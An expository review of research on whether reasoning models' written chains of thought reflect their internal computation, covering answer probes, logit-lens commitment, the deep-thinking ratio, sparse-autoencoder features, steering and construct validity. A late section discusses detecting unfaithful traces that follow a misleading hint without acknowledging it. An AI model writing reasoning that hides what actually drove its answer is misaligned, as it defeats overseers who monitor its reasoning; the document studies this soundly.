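A probe can also predict success without identifying any answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether its solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. After only four tokens of reasoning, the AUC was 0.84. Half of the problems came from an easy group, of which the model solved 85.1%, and half from a hard group, of which it solved 32.1%, so a probe that only distinguished the two groups would already have an AUC of about 0.77. Within the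 two groups, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.72. The probe therefore detected something beyond the two difficulty levels, but this could be finer differences in difficulty, so the result does not show that the model had already found a solution after four tokens.

### Commitment step by step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, including MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens converts the hidden states of a model's layers into token probabilities in the same way the model converts its final hidden state. They counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. On average, the two labels agreed at 61.9% of steps.

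Suppose a trace has ten steps, the lens shows commitment from step 3, and the answer appears in the text at step 7. The labels agree at steps 1–2 and 7–10, or 60% of the steps. They would also agree at 60% of the steps if the answer appeared in the text at step 3 and the lens showed commitment only from step 7. The average agreement of 61.9% therefore does not show that models usually settle on an answer before they write it.

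The text can easily arrive at the answer first under these definitions. A trace that lists all the options will mention the correct one early, and this counts as arriving even if the model has not chosen yet. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression is at least 16, but the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The researchers acknowledge that in such derivations the lens may detect the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

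The paper's other main result is that 58.0% of mismatches are "confabulated steps", in which the model goes on writing after its answer has stabilised. The printed criterion requires only that the two labels disagree and that the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, so a step where the text has stated the answer but the lens probability stays near zero would also qualify. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not show commitment two or more steps ahead of the text, so many of them may not continue an early decision.

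Two interventions give more direct evidence that some of these steps are idle. When the researchers replaced a confabulated step with text from another trace, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing other steps lowered it by about 2 points. When they instead cut traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. But they picked the confabulated step at which the correct answer had its highest probability, so accuracy was likely to be high there anyway. The advantage was about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles. There was no advantage on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers infer that the model was still working on the answer.

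Confidence seems to rise in a jump more often than gradually. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) rescaled a model's confidence at each step so that 0 is its level without reasoning and 1 is its level after the complete trace. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the rescaled confidence was close to 0 or 1 at most steps. In all three reasoning models examined, a significant part of the text came after the jump.

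### The word about to be written

A trace that weighs several candidate answers has to name them, and just before the model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) therefore argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that an answer probe may seem to detect the model's decision when it is only detecting the next word.

Han and colleagues used generated puzzles with several candidate answers, each appearing once and in the same role. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of them. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, a probe predicted that answer 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. The probe was right 39.3% of the time four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, its accuracy had fallen to 38.9%.

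To separate the two signals, the researchers looked at moments when they differ. They took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, at a point where it had not yet named the right one. At these 353 positions, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named (M) and another of the same kind to predict the final answer (F). The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds chance. With K candidates, it is

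Δ = [accuracy(M) − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − 1/K]

The chance level for M is higher because M is never the correct candidate, which leaves one fewer possibility. Averaged over the puzzles, the chance levels were 0.234 for M and 0.186 for F. The accuracies were 0.966 and 0.221, so

Δ = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The hidden states at these positions almost perfectly predicted which wrong candidate the model was about to discuss, but contained almost no information about the answer it would give. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.575.

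A probe can also miss a signal that is present. Han and colleagues checked for this by adding a weak artificial signal for the correct candidate to the hidden states. Even at a thirtieth of full strength, the added signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.9%. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore have been very faint, though the model could represent its answer in some other form.

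In an exploratory experiment, they replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. The 70% is not surprising, because a state just before a name is bound to influence that name. The stable answer is more interesting for anyone who counts comparisons, because it suggests that the model can discuss a different candidate without becoming more likely to choose it. The researchers did not set a threshold for a meaningful effect in advance, and they caution against treating this result as proof that the answer is insensitive to the replacement.

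Probes sometimes detect the final answer more strongly than the next word. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU, using the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues. At one of the two layers they tested, accuracy exceeded a simple baseline by 23.0 points for the option the model was about to mention and by 62.8 points for the final answer. The other layer gave similar results. Even before the model had referred to any option by its letter, the probe for the final answer beat the baseline by 40.2 points. This probe tracked the model's choice rather than the correct answer, since on the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%.

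The final answer is an easier target for a probe than the next option because it stays the same throughout a trace, while the next option keeps changing. Han and colleagues therefore do not treat the difference as a measure of how much information the states hold about each. They also cannot say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but their probes for the next option did not train reliably on the puzzles.

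### Readable answers and settled answers

The central result of Boppana and colleagues survives this objection. At the start of a trace, the model is not about to write an option, so the next word cannot easily explain why the answer is already readable. On MMLU, forced answering, which uses no probe, also gives the eventual answer early in the trace, and Han and colleagues found an early signal in a third model. The objection is stronger in the middle of a trace, where the model repeatedly names options. Some of the "shifts in belief" that Boppana and colleagues compared with verbal markers could be the probe responding to an option the model was about to mention, which may be one reason the shifts and markers did not match in timing.

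Reasoning can still change an answer that a probe can read before the reasoning is written. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. When Qwen2.5-7B judged anachronisms, the probe predicted its answers perfectly before the reasoning (an AUC of 1.000). Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 6% of the answers, but replacing it with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer changed 78%. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as held "defeasibly".

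This limits what we can conclude from calling a trace performative. When the model's reasoning agrees with its early answer, as it usually does, a probe cannot show whether the text could have changed that answer. Reasoning can leave the early answer unchanged in most traces and still determine the final answer in the others. In the Python example, the probe was 90% confident of an option that R1 then abandoned.

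Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports an early-stopping test in its web summary, *Reasoning Theater*. The researchers ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this cut token use by 67.7% and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, it cut token use by 61.3% and kept 94.9% of the accuracy. Most of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for the answer. Some of it was probably needed, although errors by the probe may explain some of the lost accuracy. Goodfire adds that a model trained only to be right has good reason to continue reasoning when it is already confident, and that "performative" does not imply any intention to deceive.

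In his study of addition, Dalton distinguishes available answers from settled ones. An answer is available at a point in a trace if the model gives it correctly when asked there. It is settled only if the model also gives it correctly at every later point tested. Forcing an answer at a single cut therefore shows only that the answer is available, since the model could lose it two steps later. Dalton also excludes cases in which the model resumes the calculation instead of answering at once, because counting them would credit the trace before the cut with work the model does after it.

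Resampling, which Bogdan and colleagues used to measure the importance of single sentences, gives a more direct test of commitment. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) applied it at successive points in traces for search problems with several valid solutions, using 24 problems for each of three models. In the typical trace, agreement between the continuations and the original solution did not reach 90% until the model was 40–80% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the model and the type of problem. Agreement rose noticeably when the model wrote down its first trial assignment. On these problems, much of the written search came before the choice was settled, so it could still affect which solution the model gave.

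## Internal measures of reasoning, and whether they also follow the words

Word counts are a doubtful guide to computation, so several groups have tried to measure reasoning inside the model instead. Answer probes detect only the answer the model is heading toward. Other measures try to capture the reasoning itself by tracking how late the model settles on each token, which internal features are active, or what path its hidden states take. But each hidden state is computed at a particular token and reflects the word the model has just read and the word it is about to write. An internal measure can therefore rise simply because the text contains different words.

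### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose to measure effort by the share of tokens on which a model settles only in its last layers. They call this share the deep-thinking ratio. The calculation for each token has four steps:

1. Use the logit lens to convert the hidden state after each layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
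2. Compare each layer's probabilities with those of the last layer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have nothing in common.
3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if that layer is at least 85% of the way up the stack, rounded up to a whole layer. In a model with 36 layers, this means layers 31 to 36.

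Suppose a model with ten layers writes three tokens, with these invented divergences:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "13" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0 |
| "so" | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0 |

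The settling depths are 3 for "and", 8 for "13" and 4 for "so". If the late layers begin at 80%, as in the paper's ten-layer illustration, they are layers 8 to 10. Only "13" settles there, so the ratio is 1/3. With the 85% cutoff, the late layers begin at layer 9, so no token counts and the ratio is zero.

The token "so" shows a weakness in the definition. Its divergence dips below 0.5 at layer 4, then rises and stays high until layer 9. Chen and colleagues track the lowest divergence so far, which they describe as a strict notion of settling, but a running minimum ignores later increases. If a token had to stay below 0.5 to count as settled, "so" would settle at layer 9, and the ratio with the 80% cutoff would double to 2/3.

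### Correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another school mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond. They sampled 25 answers per question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question set, they sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups, then correlated the ratio with the groups' average accuracy. They did the same for other measures, including self-certainty, which is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform.

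| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | 0.527 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The deep-thinking ratio has a modest lead over simpler measures. Preferring shorter answers, which requires no access to hidden states, would give a correlation of 0.594. The deep-thinking ratio did better than this method in 20 of the 32 combinations, and it beat self-certainty in 20 as well. It correlated negatively with accuracy in two combinations, both on AIME 2024, with correlations of −0.19 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort and −0.66 for Qwen3-30B.

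A correlation over five group averages also measures how steadily accuracy rises rather than how much. If five evenly spaced groups were right 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64% of the time, the correlation would be 1, but the measure would hardly help anyone pick a correct answer. Five points of unrelated data produce a correlation above 0.69 or below −0.69 about one time in five, so a single value means little. But 30 positive values out of 32 are hard to attribute to chance.

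Question difficulty may explain some of them. Chen and colleagues don't mention adjusting for it, and if a group can mix answers to different questions, the group with the highest ratios may contain more answers to easy questions.

Their selection experiment avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question. They sampled 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 94.7% this way and 92.7% with a majority vote over all 48 answers, a gain of about 0.6 of a problem out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, the score was 74.7% with selection by the ratio, 73.8% with all 48 answers, and 76.0% with selection by self-certainty.

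Calculating the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer worked about as well on AIME 2025 as using the whole trace (94.0%). In the two published traces from this model, the first 50 tokens do little more than restate the question, so whatever the ratio detects there comes before the model has checked a result or compared any options.

### Accuracy as a yardstick for effort

Chen and colleagues present the ratio as a measure of thinking effort, but they validate it against accuracy, and a model may use a lot of effort on a difficult problem and still get it wrong. The model also runs every layer for every token, whether the token is "and" or "13", so late settling means only that the logit lens doesn't show the final prediction until the later layers.

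When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning level of gpt-oss-120b, the model wrote longer traces and was more accurate, but its ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar reversal for another internal measure, which rises with the size of the changes in the hidden states. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B's value was highest with thinking mode off, when the model wrote least and scored lower than with thinking on. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the model packs its reasoning into fewer tokens when thinking is off. These explanations are plausible, but they allow a high value to mean more reasoning in one case and less in another.

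One attempt can also have a smaller share of late-settling tokens than another but more of them in total. On one AIME problem, gpt-oss-120b wrote 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were late-settling, and ended with a wrong guess. In another attempt it wrote 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% were late-settling, and got the right answer. The failed attempt therefore contained about 3,850 late-settling tokens and the successful one about 710.

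The correlations also depend on the choice of distance. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave correlations of 0.869 and 0.895, the angle between hidden states gave 0.633 and 0.172, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence gave −0.698 and 0.409. If all three distances measured how long a prediction keeps changing, we would expect their correlations to be more similar.

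### Depth and kinds of words

The ratio depends on vocabulary. In the trace that Chen and colleagues plot layer by layer, words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while numbers after "+" or "=" and the answer itself settle late. A trace with more formulas and less connecting prose will therefore tend to score higher. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) found a similar order in a small model that runs the same layers repeatedly, with whitespace needing the fewest repetitions to stabilise and content words the most.

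Vocabulary is only part of the explanation. In the plotted trace, the answer "13" settles in earlier layers once the model has already written it. The word is the same each time, but the model can copy the later occurrences. To see how much information the ratio adds beyond the mix of words, one could compare it between right and wrong attempts at the same question, using only tokens of one kind, such as numbers after an equals sign.

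Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied the idea to three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They object that it flags too many tokens to be informative on its own, and that a token can settle late without mattering for the answer. They therefore added a second measure, which picks out tokens whose last-layer states are unusually strongly related to the correct answer. According to the earlier work they build on, these tokens tend to be reflective "thinking tokens", so this measure may also pick out the familiar verbal markers.

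Between 63% and 94% of the tokens it picked also settled late. How much this overlap means depends on how many tokens settled late overall. If 80% of all tokens did, a random selection would also overlap by 80%. Yauw and colleagues also used the stricter rule, under which the divergence has to stay below the threshold. This rule can only flag more tokens than the original one, which may partly explain their complaint. Their study is a critique rather than a replication, because they did not test whether the ratio predicts accuracy.

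### Sparse autoencoders and recurring cues

A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, and people can seldom interpret any single one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the state as a sum of features, each with its own fixed direction. An SAE may have 16,000 or 65,000 features, but training penalises it for using many at once, so only a few are active at any token. Researchers name a feature based on the passages that activate it.

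Researchers usually look for reasoning features by running a model over reasoning traces and over ordinary text, then picking the features that are much more active on the traces. But "wait", "but" and "let" are also more common in the traces, so a feature that responds only to "wait" would easily pass this test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity favours such features. Their mathematical model splits a hidden state during reasoning into two parts:

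h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a recurring cue such as "wait", which is the same in every trace. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the division into steps, and it spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. The SAE's training loss includes a penalty λ for each unit of feature activity. To minimize this loss, the SAE reduces the activity of every feature by λ/2 and switches off any feature that would fall below zero. The cue loses little because it is one large component, while most of the many small components that make up the variation disappear.

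Their main theorem limits how much of the varied part survives. On average, its remaining energy (the sum of the squared activities) is at most

b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and φ is the standard normal density. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue keeps 80% of its activity. If the rest of the reasoning varies in 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% of its energy survives. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% does. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

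The theorem explains how a cue could crowd out the reasoning, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that reasoning traces have nothing in common except the cue. A real operation might have its own stable direction, as the verification mechanism did in Lee and colleagues' Countdown model. Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments, and it doesn't describe how an SAE behaves throughout training.

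### Adding the words to ordinary text

For each combination of model, layer and set of reasoning traces, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the traces from ordinary web text. They looked up the tokens on which each feature was most active, inserted a few of them into passages of web text, and measured how much the feature's activity rose. In the simplest version they inserted three tokens, and in others they inserted short phrases or tokens with their usual context. They classified each feature by its strongest response. The table gives the percentage of features whose average activity rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations (a small effect) and by at least 0.8 (a large one).

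| Models | Any effect (0.2 or more) | Large effect (0.8 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and a distilled R1 | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 | 43–56% | 1–8% |

The abstract gives the range of 45–90% for all 22 configurations, but the range covers only the 14 in the first row and includes small effects. In Gemma 2, a few words were hardly ever enough to activate a feature strongly. In Gemma 3 and the distilled R1, however, a feature picked because it was active on reasoning could easily have been a detector for a few words.

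A feature that responds to the words may still detect something else. "Wait" on a web page also signals that the writer is about to reconsider something, so a feature that tracked reconsideration might respond there too. Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with unaltered ones. Inserting unrelated tokens as a control would show how much of the response comes from disrupting the passage.

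They ran a stricter test on the features that did not respond to inserted words. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that should not. The text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and the paraphrased reasoning counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that level. None of the 248 features tested in Gemma 3 and the distilled R1 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", or to a formal academic style.

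To count as genuine, a feature had to respond reliably to reasoning, including when it was paraphrased, and not to the typical phrases alone. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. It would help to know whether a feature with a well-established meaning could pass this test. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, because a model could represent a reasoning process with a combination of features.

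### A feature for "Oh!"

Kim and colleagues make the boldest positive claim for an SAE feature. They argue that reasoning models work like a "society of thought", in which several perspectives debate within one trace. Controlling for the problem and trace length, they found perspective shifts in DeepSeek-R1's traces 21 percentage points more often than in those of DeepSeek-V3, a standard model with the same base. They also had a language model count the distinct voices in each trace. On transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, its counts correlated strongly with the real number of speakers (0.86). This is good evidence that the language model can recognise text that reads like a conversation, but a single process can also produce such text.

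Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features for a Llama model distilled from R1. They searched for features that are active mainly in conversations and chose feature 30939, which responds to tokens like "Oh!". They describe it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. They then added the feature's direction to the hidden states at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles.

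| Steering strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Positive steering also added about 5.8 verifications and 0.9 backtracks per trace, according to an LLM judge. As a control, Kim and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features, and conversational ones raised accuracy by about 4 points more than non-conversational ones. That difference is far smaller than the 27.7-point gain from feature 30939, so most of that gain comes from something more specific than conversation in general.

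The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of steering's effect on accuracy came through changes in verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining. The coefficient was 0.066 for the part that came through these three behaviours and 0.228 for the rest, so the behaviours account for only about 22% of the total effect. This estimate is less certain than the accuracy figures because the researchers controlled the steering but not the behaviours.

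Ma and colleagues' objection applies more to the interpretation of this experiment than to its result. Kim and colleagues did not select their feature by comparing reasoning with ordinary text, and they describe it as a discourse marker. But Ma and colleagues also point out that steering a feature for a cue makes the model more likely to write the cue, which can change the text that follows. In Countdown, writing "Oh!" or "wait" may lead the model to try another combination, which it often has to do to solve the puzzle. This would explain the higher accuracy without any internal debate.

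One could separate these explanations by steering the feature while banning the exclamations, and by inserting the exclamations without steering. If accuracy rose only when the model could write the words, the effect would depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues ran part of this comparison using a different steering direction, and found that steering usually raised accuracy more than appending "wait" did.

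Steering doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified each of the three top-ranked features in a Gemma 3 model, its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, although Ma and colleagues report "minimal changes" in their abstract. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped giving answers in a readable form.

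The word-cue objection applies more strongly to another of Kim and colleagues' findings. When they turned the feature up, a trace activated about 316 more distinct features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise, after adjusting for length. They take this as internal evidence of more diverse perspectives. But one of the personality features that became more active represents "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", and a trace full of exclamations would activate it through wording alone. Inserting the same exclamations into ordinary text would show how many of these features respond to them.

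### The path of the hidden states

Another approach treats the successive hidden states at one layer as points along a path. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures how direct this path is by dividing the distance between its start and end by its total length, so a straight path scores 1.

Directness falls as a path gets longer. In a random walk with steps of equal size, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Hard problems lead to longer traces, which lowers directness and raises raw word counts even if nothing else about the computation changes.

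Gjølbye and colleagues therefore removed the part of directness that trace length predicts. They studied 500 problems in each of three areas and compared six reasoning models with standard models from the same families. In programming, the correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction. The table gives the median correlations after it. (Satisfiability problems ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.)

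| Problems | Reasoning models | Standard models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

After the correction, harder programming problems were associated with more direct paths in reasoning models but not in standard ones. This contrast was weak in mathematics and nearly absent in satisfiability problems, so it isn't a general signature of reasoning training.

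The researchers then had three LLM judges label each sentence of the programming traces. In the four models distilled from R1, the labels for changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty helped to account statistically for the link between difficulty and directness. QwQ-32B showed the same tendency more weakly. In Phi-4-Reasoning, verification was the strongest correlate, and uncertainty had no such effect.

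This is evidence that counts of some behaviours correlate with an internal measure, at least in programming. But the path consists of hidden states at the same sentences the judges labelled. When a model changes strategy, it also starts writing about something else, and the new words alone could move its hidden states in a new direction. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge this and call the relationship descriptive. They also tried to change the paths by pushing hidden states along a direction that encodes difficulty, but stronger pushes did not produce correspondingly larger changes. A useful test would be to have the model read reworded versions of the same traces, since a measure of reasoning should change little when only the wording changes.

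### Internal and visible trajectories

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of a reasoning trace with what the model's hidden states represent as the model writes it. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's final states at that token and later ones. For a given hidden state, the lens gives the words that the state makes the model more likely to write.

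The researchers divided each trace into five phases and looked for words whose directions best separate faithful from unfaithful traces, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A classifier then used how strongly the hidden states align with these words, at which layers and phases, and how the alignment changes. In effect, the method applies a word list to hidden states instead of to the text. The researchers also built a visible trajectory from the word frequencies in each phase. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, the internal and visible trajectories moved together more closely in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, especially towards the end.

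The table gives their balanced accuracy averaged over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of accuracy on faithful traces and accuracy on unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. In the Qwen column, the hidden states come from Qwen3-4B, but the judge is Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Qwen | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory classifier | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.637 | 0.644 |
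| LLM judge reading the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |

Wang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B as they read finished traces, most of which were written by other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "internal" trajectory therefore belongs mostly to a reader. (Llama 3.1 8B is one of the four models that wrote the traces in four of the datasets, so there the reader and the writer are sometimes the same.) A reader's hidden states depend only on the question and the text, so they cannot contain anything that the writer computed and left out. The classifier must be using information in the text that the judges, which were also small models, missed.

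The classifier did best on BonaFide (0.852 with Qwen and 0.884 with Llama), a dataset in which every trace follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer. A trace is labeled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint and unfaithful otherwise. The classifier can therefore succeed by detecting whether the text mentions the hint, so these scores are also weak evidence about the computation behind the answer. Researchers would have to record the hidden states of the model that writes each trace to find out whether unfaithful reasoning involves different internal computation.

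## How to validate a count against internal computation

Nobody can look up how often a model really verified an answer, so there is no direct standard for judging a word count or an internal measure. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety, intelligence and other attributes they cannot observe. In the 1950s they worked out how to test a measure without such a standard.

### Construct validity

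Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called an unobservable attribute of this kind a construct. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with sweating under other threats and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with career goals. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores fit a network of such predictions.

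*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) divided these predictions into two groups. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity). The paper warned that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected the raters' general impression of their classmates more than courtesy.

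An LLM judge could have the same weakness. Suppose its counts of verification and expressed doubt correlate at 0.70, but its verification count correlates at only 0.20 with how often the model catches errors. The judge would then mostly be measuring something the two labels share, such as a chatty style. Agreement with a second LLM judge would not show that the count is valid, because Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between similar methods as reliability and only agreement between very different methods as validity.

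Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a measure is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a verification count correlates at 0.50 with the rate of caught errors and at 0.60 with trace length. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in the count associated with that variable. Tentatively, at least 25% of the variation reflects verification, and at least 36% does not if we define verification as independent of length. The share that reflects verification would then lie between 25% and 64%. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed this advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

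### When verbal reports track processes

Psychologists have also disputed whether people can report on their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, Maier asked subjects to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When subjects were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some subjects had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, and all of them said it had helped and the swinging cord had not.

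Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer a plausible cause of their behaviour instead of observing the real one. They proposed that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than a guess by an outsider who knows the general situation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application, judged the applicant, and reported how five factors had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for judgments of intelligence and −0.31 for liking. Outsiders who had not read the application were about as accurate on each judgment. Each correlation rests on only five factors, and critics who reanalysed the data found signs that the women did have some access to how they made their judgments.

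A second model's prediction from the question alone is a useful baseline for validating counts from reasoning traces. A verification count should predict whether the first model will catch an error more accurately than this baseline does.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends largely on how the researcher obtains it. People who think aloud while they work can voice what they are currently attending to, whereas people who must explain their actions afterwards often have no relevant memory to consult, so they infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon also distinguished between claiming to have used subgoals, which anyone can do, and naming specific subgoals that fit the solution, which is hard to do without having used them. By this standard, "I have verified the answer" is weak evidence of a check, and "95 − 59 = 36" is better evidence.

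They also found that reports leave out steps that practice has made automatic, so a missing report does not show that a process was absent. The same is probably true of models. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that models often run several reasoning pathways in parallel while writing a chain of thought, so a check on one of them might never appear in the text.

The comparison with people is limited. In Ericsson and Simon's account, people can think aloud without changing how they think. A model's written reasoning, however, becomes part of its later input, and training may have shaped the wording for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting.

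### "This model verified its answer four times"

To test this claim, we need to define verification without relying on words. We define a verification as an operation that compares a result with other information and whose outcome depends on whether the result is right. The claim then has two parts: the model carried out such operations, and it did so four times. Eight tests can help assess it, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

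People and LLM judges first have to agree on which passages are checks. If rewording the judge's prompt changes the count from four to one, the count isn't a reliable measure, although the model may still have checked its work. Agreement is not enough, because a judge can give the right label for the wrong reason. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) offers a way to detect this. Relevant context should help a judge that applies the concept, so if context makes the labels worse, the judge is probably relying on surface features.

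Researchers can control for difficulty and length by comparing attempts at the same question and dividing counts by the number of tokens. If attempts with many checks per token catch errors no more often than attempts with few, the raw count probably reflected difficulty or length. These controls can also remove real differences, because a careful model may check more on hard problems and every check adds tokens.

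Two editing tests separate the wording of a check from its content. One removes the words and keeps the check, and the other inserts the words without a check. For the sum 36 + 59 = 95, the edits could produce these passages:

| Passage | Seventeen-term list | Real checks in the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check: 95 − 59 = 36." | 1 | 1 |
| "95 − 59 = 36, as it should be." | 0 | 1 |
| "Wait, let me check. Yes, that works." | 1 | 0 |
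| "So the total is 95." | 0 | 0 |

The list gives the right result for the first and last passages, so it could look accurate on ordinary traces, where words and checks often occur together. If a paraphrase that keeps all four checks lowers the count to zero, or adding an empty "let me check" raises it to five, the count measures wording. The count might still indicate checks in unedited text, but only while the model's style stays the same. People also need to confirm that the paraphrase kept the subtraction.

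Inserted words can affect what the model does next if it continues the trace. A model may respond to an inserted "wait" by starting a genuine check, just as some sparse-autoencoder features respond to injected words. That check would occur in the continuation, so the inserted phrase itself would still not count as a check.

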